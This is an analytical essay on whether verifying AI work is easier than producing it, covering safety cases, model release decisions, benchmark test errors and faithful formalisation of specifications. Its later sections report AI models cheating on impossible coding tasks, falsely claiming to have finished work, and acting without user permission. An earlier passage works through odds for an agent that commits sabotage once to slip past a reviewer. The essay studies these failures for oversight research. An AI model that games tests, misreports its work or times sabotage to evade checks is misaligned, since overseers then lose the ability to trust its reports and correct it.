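John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, denies that checking is, in general, easier than producing. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The writer needs only one program that stops and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle any program.

He thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from NP. By definition, the class contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the observation that checking is easier than producing amounts to saying that this is true when checking is easy, which he calls a rather less impressive claim.

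A defender replied that the checker doesn't have to judge everything. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and somebody brings one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, you can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. A gatekeeper does the same when it refuses anything that comes without a proof.

Wentworth answered that sending work back helps only when you notice you are unsure, and someone who wants to deceive you will look for work that seems clearly fine and isn't. For example, he said it is easier to write a secure program than to verify that someone else's program is secure. He also thinks reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he argued, almost nobody would agree to review. The defender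 replied that if making an error carried the same penalty, nobody would write papers either.

The defender's main reply was that people can get help with finding flaws. A hole in a program may be very hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once somebody else has found it, and AI systems can do the searching. He had looked at entries to a contest for writing harmful code that seems innocent, and found that lay people could quickly recognise the tricks once somebody explained them. Wentworth countered that lawyers in jury trials point out the flaws in each other's cases, and he thinks juries still get the answer wrong very often.

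They also disagreed about how often a checker needs to succeed. The defender said that catching fraud with a reasonable probability is enough for delegation to work. Whether that is enough depends on how many chances the checker gets. If a reviewer catches each act of sabotage 30% of the time, an agent that commits ten of them has a 97% chance of being caught at least once. But an agent that needs to succeed only once, and waits for the moment that matters, has a 70% chance of going undetected.

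### Why everyday experience may mislead

People constantly delegate by buying phones, hiring plumbers and trusting published research, and it mostly seems to go well. Wentworth thinks this experience is a biased sample, partly because people prefer to delegate tasks whose results they can check, and those tasks also make good businesses.

Faults that people miss also bias the sample. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) says that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find a fault he hadn't noticed. Buyers who can't see a fault won't pay to avoid it, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, whose faults he and Paul Christiano have argued about at length.

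Suppose you own 100 things, and 40 of them have a fault that would have been worth paying to avoid, but you have noticed only five of those faults. As far as you know, the other 95 things are fine. You may also think you are good at spotting faults, since every fault you know about is one that somebody spotted. You would not learn about the 35 faults you missed from your own experience.

One commenter had the opposite experience. When he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he would never have thought of. He added that a buyer only needs to end up better off, even if the product could have been improved. This is a good answer for household goods, where a hidden fault does little harm, but a poor one for a safety assessment, where a single hidden fault could be disastrous.

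The defender in the earlier exchange suggested that a better way to settle the matter is to look at areas where the truth eventually comes out. If two people disagree about whether a program has a security hole, one of them can try to break in. Researchers could also look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how common they are. Wentworth agrees that his view is testable but thinks testing it would take a lot of work, because it would mean studying many different things in depth.

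A failure doesn't always reveal its cause. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 people each make one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once. The launch fails, and the person who made the yellow connector still doesn't know whether it caused the failure. A laboratory whose safety plan failed could be in the same position, with many studies behind the decision and no easy way to tell which one was wrong.

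Wentworth thinks there is about zero chance that Christiano is basically right about checking. He still sees a significant chance that AI will successfully do most alignment research, although he doesn't expect it to work in the usual case. Christiano and Wiblin report that Christiano, in his 2026 lectures, put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano now leads work on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

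## How much of a high-stakes decision reduces to checkable claims

How much Wentworth's objection matters depends on what share of the questions behind a serious decision people have to settle by judgement. If mechanical checks could settle nearly all of them, people could be poor judges and still decide well. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that share for the release of an AI model or any other high-stakes decision.

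### Why nobody has a figure

The share of a decision that reduces to checkable claims depends partly on how people count the claims, even when the decision stays the same. Suppose a laboratory runs a model through 2,000 test scenarios, a program marks each one pass or fail, and the staff conclude that the scenarios resemble real use closely enough to justify a release. If the test run counts as one claim and the staff's conclusion as another, half of the claims are checkable. If each scenario's result counts as a claim, the figure is 2,000 out of 2,001, or 99.95%.

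*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a related quantity, the verifiable share of the AI work in use. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as AI systems get more computing power, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which stay scarce. This widens the "measurability gap" between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. The gap determines the verifiable share, which separates productive work from work that is merely plausible.

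Under this definition, the share can fall even if no single piece of work becomes harder to check. Suppose reviewers can read 100 reports a month and agents write 100. If the agents' output doubles every four months, they will write 800 a month after a year, and the reviewers will be able to read only 12.5% of them. If a program could check the reports, it could check all 800.

Reviewers may also become scarcer. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports Catalini's worry that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people learn to check. Catalini and his co-authors doubt that AI can make up for the loss by checking AI, because the systems may make the same errors.

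According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, a series on measuring what AI can do, all existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks, and long software projects are fuzzier than the tests that represent them. If so, the share of benchmark tasks with automatic graders overstates the share of professional work that can be checked.

When a task has no answer key, benchmark builders need experts to grade it, or a model that grades as experts would. In Baig and colleagues' work on safety research proposals, the best model's advantage over guessing was little more than a third of the experts'. Models probably do better in fields where experts agree more readily.

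The share also varies greatly from one decision to another, and a distinction in *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) helps explain why. Human judgement is the ground truth for what Cunningham calls internal properties, such as whether a text is readable, while the ground truth for external properties, such as whether a medical treatment works, is in the world. He predicts that documents will come with checklists that AI models have verified.

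One of his examples is a tax return, which a model can compare with each of the tax rules. The rules define a correct return, so once somebody has confirmed the figures for income and expenses, the question of whether the return is correct reduces almost entirely to checkable claims. Another example is a hospital's plan for preventing infections, which a model can compare with the relevant protocols. But a plan that follows every protocol could still fail to reduce infections, because the result depends on the hospital's wards, its staff and the bacteria.

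The only weak points in a decision are the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Cunningham counts whether a joke is funny as easy to verify, and whether a program fulfils its specification as hard.

### Checks that cost too much and checks that don't exist

A task can meet one condition of verifier's law, agreement on what a good solution is, without meeting another, a fast check. Wei gives the example of naming a Dutch footballer. Everyone agrees what makes an answer right, but somebody still has to look up an obscure player. Cheaper AI will make this kind of check almost free but will help much less with a question that has no check at all, so it helps to sort hard-to-check tasks by what makes them hard.

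| Why checking is hard | Example | What better and cheaper AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| It takes too long | Whether every citation in a long legal memo is accurate | Removes most of the difficulty |
| Somebody has to build the check first | Whether a program reproduces a research result | AI can draft the check, but people have to approve it |
| The attempts are too poor to grade | The same task, given to a weak model | Removes the difficulty |
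| The answer comes late | Whether a hospital's plan prevents infections | Little, except through better forecasts |
| The test would be dangerous | Whether a model would take control if it could | Little, except through better indirect evidence |
| The fact is hidden | Whether a model meant to mislead a user | Depends on progress in reading neural networks |
| People disagree about the criterion | How much privacy to give up for security | Nothing, because people still have to choose |

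A task can look uncheckable because the attempts at it are poor. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models released over three years on one research-reproduction task. The oldest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, but a finer measure showed steady progress years before such a check would have. Some tasks that people now call uncheckable may look that way for the same reason.

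Companies also have a strong reason to make expensive checks cheap. Cunningham gives a formula for a team that has *n* ideas of unknown value and can pay a cost *c* to find out what any one of them is worth. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that an idea is worth less than *t*. The team should go on checking until it finds an idea worth more than a cutoff *σ*, the point at which the expected improvement from one more check equals its cost. The expected gain, after paying for the checks, is

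∫₀^σ (1 − *F*(*t*)ⁿ) d*t*.

Suppose an idea is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. If each check costs 0.08, the team should stop checking once it finds an idea worth at least 0.6, and it expects to gain 0.42 from one idea and 0.60 from ten. If checks are free, it expects 0.50 from one idea and 0.91 from ten. Going from one idea to ten adds 0.18 when checks cost 0.08 and 0.41 when they are free, so the more ideas a company has, the more it should be willing to spend on making checks cheaper. Because AI systems produce ideas in huge numbers, there is good reason to expect fewer tasks that are merely expensive to check. The same reasoning doesn't apply to tasks where the test would be dangerous or people disagree about the criterion.

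### The release of Claude Opus 5.5

Releasing an AI model involves most of these difficulties at once. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, a document describing how the company tested the model and what risks it found. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains most of the claims behind the release. It describes the evidence briefly, so some labels in the last column below are inferences.

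| Claim | Evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do what is needed to create novel chemical or biological weapons | It has several of the weaknesses that ruled this out for an earlier model, Mythos 5.1 | Tested on samples, then judged by people |
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and outside tests agree | Measured, then judged by people |
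| It shows no sign of being able to develop novel cyberattacks | Anthropic's own suite of cyber tests | Tested on samples, then judged by people |
| Its cyber safeguards hold up | Testers have found no way past them of critical severity | Tested on samples |
| It handles harmful and harmless requests about as well as Opus 5 | Rates of good responses on standard evaluations | Tested on samples, with a grader marking each response |
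| It behaves well in simulated situations that tempt it to misbehave | An automated behavioural audit | Scored by a model |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | The argument in a separate risk report | Judged by people |

None of these claims has a proof. The audit has the widest coverage. It tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that no model has scored better on it. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number of scenarios at roughly 2,000. If each scenario counted as a claim, the audit would contain hundreds of claims for every other claim in the table.

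Two of the claims are that a search found nothing, so their value depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic improved the search in general by having outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, test the model before release.

Anthropic assumed that Opus 5.5 could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, and added safeguards. Showing that the model could not help anyone do this would have required ruling out every way it might help. Testing whether the safeguards work is easier than testing everything the model might know. A cautious assumption can often replace a check in this way, but it means refusing some legitimate requests.

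Other results are mixed, and somebody has to weigh them. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Tests can measure each of these differences but can't establish how much extra help with surveillance is acceptable in exchange for less help with weapons.

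The claim about replacing researchers has become harder to check as models have improved, because a test can rule out an ability only if the model fails. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it could no longer use its usual methods to rule out that the model had crossed the next safety threshold for autonomous research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new system card in detail, pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had relied on a survey of its employees. He agreed that Anthropic could release the model but thought the procedure had broken down. In July, he complained in *Claude Opus 5* that models had saturated the autonomy tests and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes".

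For Opus 5.5, Anthropic cites the pace of its own development. Staff can measure that pace, but they have to estimate what it would have been without AI to judge how much of any change AI caused. So over about seven months, this claim came to depend much less on tests and more on judgement. Better AI makes it harder to check claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability, even though it makes proofs and programs easier to check, which are usually what people have in mind when they expect mechanical checks to cover a growing share of oversight.

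The most important claim in the table is that the risk from misalignment is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides it into eight claims, most of them worded as likelihoods. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Four arguments support this. Each alone supports at most "unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent they are, as with the ten papers on scheming. Another claim is that if such misalignment exists, the company's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

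The estimated risk depends heavily on what "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" mean. Suppose a model with this kind of misalignment would certainly attempt a catastrophe. If the phrases mean 5% and 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6), or 2%. If they mean 1% and 75%, it is 0.01 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.25%. A laboratory with a limit of 1% could release the model under the second reading but not the first.

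Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, and the report lists reasons the assessment could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken several rows of the table at once.

### What OpenAI wants before a training run

OpenAI is trying to make such arguments more systematic. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six days after Opus 5.5 came out, says laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for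 aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines apply to training runs and not to deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so the decision is whether to let a run start or continue. A program can easily check compliance with many of the recommendations. The checkable ones include storing records of agents' actions where nobody can overwrite them, hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it, and pausing the run automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

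Other recommendations depend on people. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, another member of staff writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can stop the run.

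Anthropic's two documents mostly state conclusions about a model and give evidence for them, while OpenAI's guidelines mostly list precautions that a careful laboratory takes. Precautions are easier to check than conclusions, so OpenAI's approach would score better on any count of checkable items. Even if a laboratory took every precaution, reviewers would still have to decide whether the run was safe enough. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement on present practice, but doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

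Documents of this kind may also become less informative as AI gets better at writing them. Cunningham models a reader who can't observe the quality *q* of a piece of work and sees only a signal

*s* = *q* + *p*,

where *p* is polish. While good work tends to be polished, *s* is a reliable guide to *q*. Once AI makes polish cheap for everyone, it no longer distinguishes good work from bad. A long and orderly safety case used to be hard to produce without thinking carefully about safety. If an agent can write one in an hour, reviewers will have to look past the document to the evidence. Cunningham adds that cheaper ways of checking quality directly would help readers, so the outcome depends on which gets cheaper faster.

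### Nine proofs and one judgement

Even an accurate count of checkable claims can mislead. Consider a decision that is right only if ten independent claims are all true. A laboratory has proved nine of them, and its staff are 80% confident in the tenth. Their confidence in the decision should be

1⁹ × 0.8 = 0.8.

The checkable share is 90%, and the decision still has a one in five chance of being wrong.

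The claims don't have to be independent for this to hold. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the separate claims, the probability that all of them are true always satisfies

1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ.

If a decision depends on ten claims that are each 98% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is between 80% and 98%, and about 82% if the claims are independent. The upper limit matters most here because proving one claim can never make the probability that all are true higher than that of the least certain claim.

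How much nine proofs add depends on how doubtful the nine claims were before. With the tenth claim at 80%, the figures for independent claims are:

| Confidence in each of the nine before the proofs | Confidence in the decision before | Confidence in the decision after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 80% |
| 98% | 67% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 79% | 80% |

Proving the nine claims is extremely valuable if people were unsure of them and nearly worthless if everybody already believed them. A laboratory that proves whatever is easiest may well end up on the bottom row, because the easiest claims to prove are often ones that nobody doubted.

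The arithmetic is different when safeguards back each other up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, such as sandboxes and monitoring, where one layer can prevent harm if another fails. If two independent layers each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. And if somebody proves that one layer is enough by itself and will hold, it no longer matters whether the others do. The percentage of claims proved is therefore of little use until people know how the claims fit together, since one proof out of ten is enough in that case, but nine out of ten are too few when a decision needs all ten claims.

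Real decisions mix the two patterns. In Anthropic's risk report, catastrophe requires both a misaligned model and safeguards that fail to stop it, so alignment and safeguards back each other up. But the report also depends on the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, that is, that Anthropic has thought of the ways things could go badly wrong. If it has missed one, the alignment tests and the safeguards may both fail to cover it. This claim has no backup, and it is a judgement about what nobody has thought of.

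### When checking nine of ten still helps

A laboratory needs all ten claims to hold to justify releasing a model, but one failed claim is enough to justify holding it back. Mechanical checks are therefore often enough to reject a model, though they can never justify a release alone because the tenth claim requires judgment. If each of the nine checkable claims holds for 90% of candidate models and failures are independent, checks will reject 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, of candidates before anyone has to judge the tenth claim.

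According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, largely because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. People still had to decide that the decline was too large to accept, but they didn't have to settle whether the model was safe in every other respect.

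Proving some claims also gives reviewers more time for the others. Suppose a team has 100 hours to review ten claims and spends ten hours on each. The reviewers find nothing wrong with the tenth claim and are 80% confident in it. Of the remaining 20 points of doubt, 15 concern ordinary mistakes, and each further ten hours of review would expose half of any that exist. The other 5 concern errors that all the reviewers share and would never notice. If the other nine claims were proved instead, the reviewers could spend the 90 freed hours on the tenth. If they still found nothing wrong, they would have almost ruled out ordinary mistakes, and their confidence should rise to about 0.80/0.85, or 94%.

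This depends heavily on the kind of doubt. If all 20 points of doubt were about shared errors, like physicists' belief in the aether, the extra 90 hours would leave confidence at 80%. The team would do better to spend the time finding reviewers with different assumptions.

It also depends on whether the laboratory spends the saved time on the tenth claim. Murray describes companies that deploy systems before people have fully checked them, because production is fast and cheap and competitors do the same. A laboratory under that pressure might use the proofs to release models more often. If it made five releases in the time one used to take, and each decision had an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

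## Whether checks capture what people meant

The calculation with nine proofs treated every proved claim as certain, which is right only if each formal statement matches what people meant. This match should be easiest to get in code and mathematics, because a program or theorem has an exact meaning once written formally. If people often write wrong checks even there, they have little reason to expect better checks for persuasion or harm.

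### How a correct proof can establish the wrong thing

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes its main example from university mathematics: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its endpoints, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included.) For a function *f* on a compact set *K*, the conclusion in symbols is

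∃*x* ∈ *K*, ∀*y* ∈ *K*: *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*).

In words, there is one point *x* where *f* is at least as high as it is anywhere else in *K*. Now suppose a translator swaps the first two parts:

∀*y* ∈ *K*, ∃*x* ∈ *K*: *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*).

The new statement means only that for each point there is some point at least as high, and the proof is to choose *x* = *y*. It holds for any function on any set, including *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has no maximum. Lean would accept the proof, which is valid. *The Faithfulness Gap* warns that wrong statements are most likely to go unnoticed when they remain provable, because someone who sees only that a proof passed can't tell whether it proves the deep theorem or the trivial one.

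A word-for-word translation of the English sentence is false, because the empty set counts as compact and no function has a maximum on it. The correct Lean version adds the assumption that *K* has at least one member, which mathematicians take for granted.

A proof can also rest on an assumption that can never hold. Suppose a bank wants to verify its withdrawal program. If *b* is a customer's balance, *a* the amount requested and *w*(*b*, *a*) the balance afterwards, the contract might be

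0 < *a* ≤ *b* → *w*(*b*, *a*) = *b* − *a*.

Another team at the bank records withdrawals as negative numbers, so somebody adds the assumption *a* < 0 to the contract, which already assumes *a* > 0. No amount meets both assumptions, so every program satisfies the contract, including one that sets the balance to zero whenever a customer asks for cash. A computer can often catch this fault by checking whether any input meets all the assumptions.

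Requirements that nobody wrote down are harder to catch. Even if the bank removes the bad assumption, the contract covers only the customer's account. A program could subtract the right amount from that account, empty every other account at the bank, and pass. The bank could fix this by adding a clause that requires all other balances to stay the same. But searching the contract would not reveal that the clause was missing, because the contract never mentions other accounts.

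### How often the checks are wrong

Most checks on AI work are tests or answer keys, and three recent audits looked for faults in widely used ones.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of its 500 coding tasks, which models often failed | At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests or descriptions |
| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public coding tasks by automatic screening, then 286 suspect ones in detail | About 30% of the 731 were broken |
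| FrontierMath | 350 difficult mathematics problems | 42% contained errors |

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads a description of a fault, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept the 500 that looked sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

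In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another task comes from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that models had failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Auditing failed tasks would reveal overly strict tests, but overly loose tests would be among the tasks that models passed, which OpenAI did not audit.

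Tests that are too loose matter more for oversight than tests that are too strict, because they let bad work through rather than wasting good work. The July 2026 audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives some idea of how common loose tests are. An automatic filter examined the tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both counts could be too low, since nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter passed.

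The AI agents and the engineers differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. So the agents were weakest on the fault that an overseer would most want to catch.

OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

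FrontierMath has answer keys instead of test suites. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a model submits a short program that returns its answer. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 of 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed.

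Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The old version would therefore have been almost as useful for identifying the best model, but anyone using it to judge whether a model had reached a dangerous level of skill would have underestimated the model. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own safety decisions, which depend partly on benchmark results.

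In defence of mechanical checks, all these errors were found, most are easy to fix, and AI tools made the searches much less work. But thousands of people use these benchmarks, and companies compete on them, so the errors were unusually likely to be noticed. A test suite that an agent writes for one internal experiment may never be reviewed.

### What models do when a check can be met without the work

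A wrong check does more damage when the system being checked exploits it. Developers measure how often models do this by giving them coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly, so any pass must come from cheating. Bowkis and colleagues cite results showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the task in 29% of samples.

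These figures measure different kinds of misbehaviour, so they can't rank the two models, but each can be compared with figures for the same company's other models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran the GPT-5.5 test. OpenAI's system card gives rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex on the same task, so GPT-5.5 did a good deal worse than those earlier models. It took no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour.

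For Anthropic, *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates with and without an instruction not to cheat:

| Impossible tasks | Model | No such instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
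| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling Mythos Preview not to cheat reduced its cheating on both coding and computer tasks, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on computer tasks after being told not to. Small differences deserve little weight because the four coding rates could come from as few as 40 attempts each. If Anthropic ran only 40, the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% is three attempts.

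Stronger models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that it is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work. This is a different measure, so it doesn't show whether false claims of completion became more common, but it gives no reason to think that the problem is going away by itself.

Impossible tasks are rare in ordinary work, but hard ones aren't, and a pass tells an overseer less as the tasks get harder. Suppose an agent honestly solves a share *h* of its tasks and successfully cheats on a share *c* of the rest. Cheating then accounts for this share of its passes:

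(1 − *h*)*c* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*c*).

If *c* is 45% and the agent can honestly solve 90% of its tasks, about 5% of its passes are cheats. If it can honestly solve only 40%, about 40% of its passes are cheats. These estimates are pessimistic, because some cheating would fail and an agent may cheat less when a task is merely difficult. Still, overseers most need reliable checks on work at the edge of what an agent can do, where it also has the most to gain by cheating.

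A model can pass a check without doing the work, even when it isn't trying to cheat. OpenAI identified 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and GPT-5.2 solved them. In its written reasoning for one task, the model recalled the software's release notes, which mention a setting that the tests require but the description omits. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

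### Why easy proofs deserve suspicion

A proof checker blocks most of these tricks, because the author of a proof can't alter the statement or look up a stored answer, but the statement itself may not match the intended problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The benchmark uses the Comparator tool to confirm that each submission proves or disproves the official Lean statement. Fifty of the statements came from a Google collection, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch's staff are not Lean experts. They warn that "errors may exist" and are looking for experts to check the statements.

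Even a few wrong statements could do a lot of harm in a benchmark like this, because a wrong statement is often much easier to settle than the real problem. Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 unsolved problems and can solve 1% of them when they are stated correctly. People have mistranslated 20 of the statements, which made 10 of those easy. The system will return about 20 valid proofs, and half of them will prove the wrong thing, although only 2% of the statements were wrong. This can happen without any dishonesty if the system tries every problem and returns whatever proofs it finds.

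The sensible response is to review the statements that a system proves. Epoch can do this easily because GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems in the official run and 5 across all attempts. A laboratory that accepts thousands of proofs a week would have to review thousands of statements, and it could not treat a surprisingly quick proof as a sign of success.

### How faithfully models translate

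Autoformalisation is the translation of ordinary mathematical language into formal statements, and a translation is faithful if it preserves the meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports a pilot study in which 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis had drifted from the original in at least one way. Similarly, Bursuc and colleagues found that about a quarter of successful vericoding results had weak or badly translated specifications. Both samples were small, so neither figure should be read as a rate for translation in general.

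Lean's own acceptance of a statement is a poor guide to its meaning. *Sage* (2026) notes that a draft can drop a critical assumption, or reduce the claim to something trivial, and still compile. *MathAtlas* (2026) therefore counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and is also faithful. The difficulty is in measuring the second part, and there is a reason why no program can do it completely. Let *U* be the set of input and output pairs that the user has in mind, and *F* the set that the formula accepts. The translation is correct only if

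*F* = *U*.

If *F* contains something outside *U*, the formula is too loose, and if *U* contains something outside *F*, it is too strict. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives the example of a program that must return the last position in a list, counting from 0, where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 the answer is 1. One formula accepts every intended answer but also accepts −1 for this list. Another accepts only positions where the list goes down, so it rejects the correct answer of −1 for a list that never does. A computer may be able to compare two formulas, but it can't compare either with *U*, because only the user knows what *U* is.

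So every automatic measure of faithfulness is a proxy, and each fails in its own characteristic way. One method translates the formal statement back into English and compares the result with the original English. *FormalRx* (2026) points out that back-translation can hide an error in the formal statement. A model that sees the swapped version of the maximum theorem, for instance, might recognise the famous result it resembles and write that down instead.

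Another idea is to produce two translations separately and have a prover test whether they are equivalent. If each is wrong 19% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 3.6% of cases, and those will pass only if both are wrong in the same way. But models trained on similar text probably misread the same sentences. If they shared every misreading, the two translations would always agree, and 19% would still be wrong.

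Context makes it harder to check whether a formal statement captures what people meant. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that a statement takes its meaning from the definitions around it and from unstated conventions. They built a benchmark of 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, supplied the relevant context and assumptions, and linked the phrases that correspond. A verdict on the whole statement doesn't show which phrase is wrong or which interpretation the judge had in mind. The benchmark has 4,982 links, so a reviewer has about 11 to judge for each pair.

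### Asking the user

Only the user knows what they meant, so Lahiri wants tools that ask the user as few questions as possible, and well-chosen ones. One such tool, TiCoder, has a model write several candidate programs from the same request, then looks for an input on which they disagree. Given the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should produce [2, 2]. A user who answers no rules out every candidate that keeps duplicates, without reading any code. If each answer halved the candidates, four answers would pick one program out of 16.

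Researchers tested the tool with 15 professional developers, who judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without it and 84% of the time with it. The developers also reported less mental effort when they used it. This is the most encouraging result on the specification gap, though it comes from few people and short benchmark problems.

TiCoder can generate questions only from disagreements between candidates, so if all 16 make the same mistake and agree on every input, it generates none. In the bank example, the question of other people's accounts would come up only if at least one candidate handled them differently.

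Models can also write the checks, and people can measure how useful these are by trying them on known bugs. In a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions that models wrote from plain-English descriptions caught one in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. Because they missed the rest, they are useful alongside other checks but would be a poor replacement for them.

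Automated tests of specifications have a better record against human reviewers. The tool that exposed the empty-list fault in a specification that experts had called "strong" found five faulty items in that evaluation in total, all of which the human labellers had missed. Three had the wrong label, and two contained copy-and-paste inconsistencies.

The most complete success Lahiri describes is in network software, where a system called 3DGen translates the published standards for data formats into a specialised language. Another tool then uses the translation to generate a program that provably reads the format correctly. 3DGen has done this for 20 formats, including some that every web browser relies on. Engineers had already spent years making those standards precise, so 3DGen started with a much more exact description than a one-sentence request would provide.

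### Whether a specification is easier to review than a program

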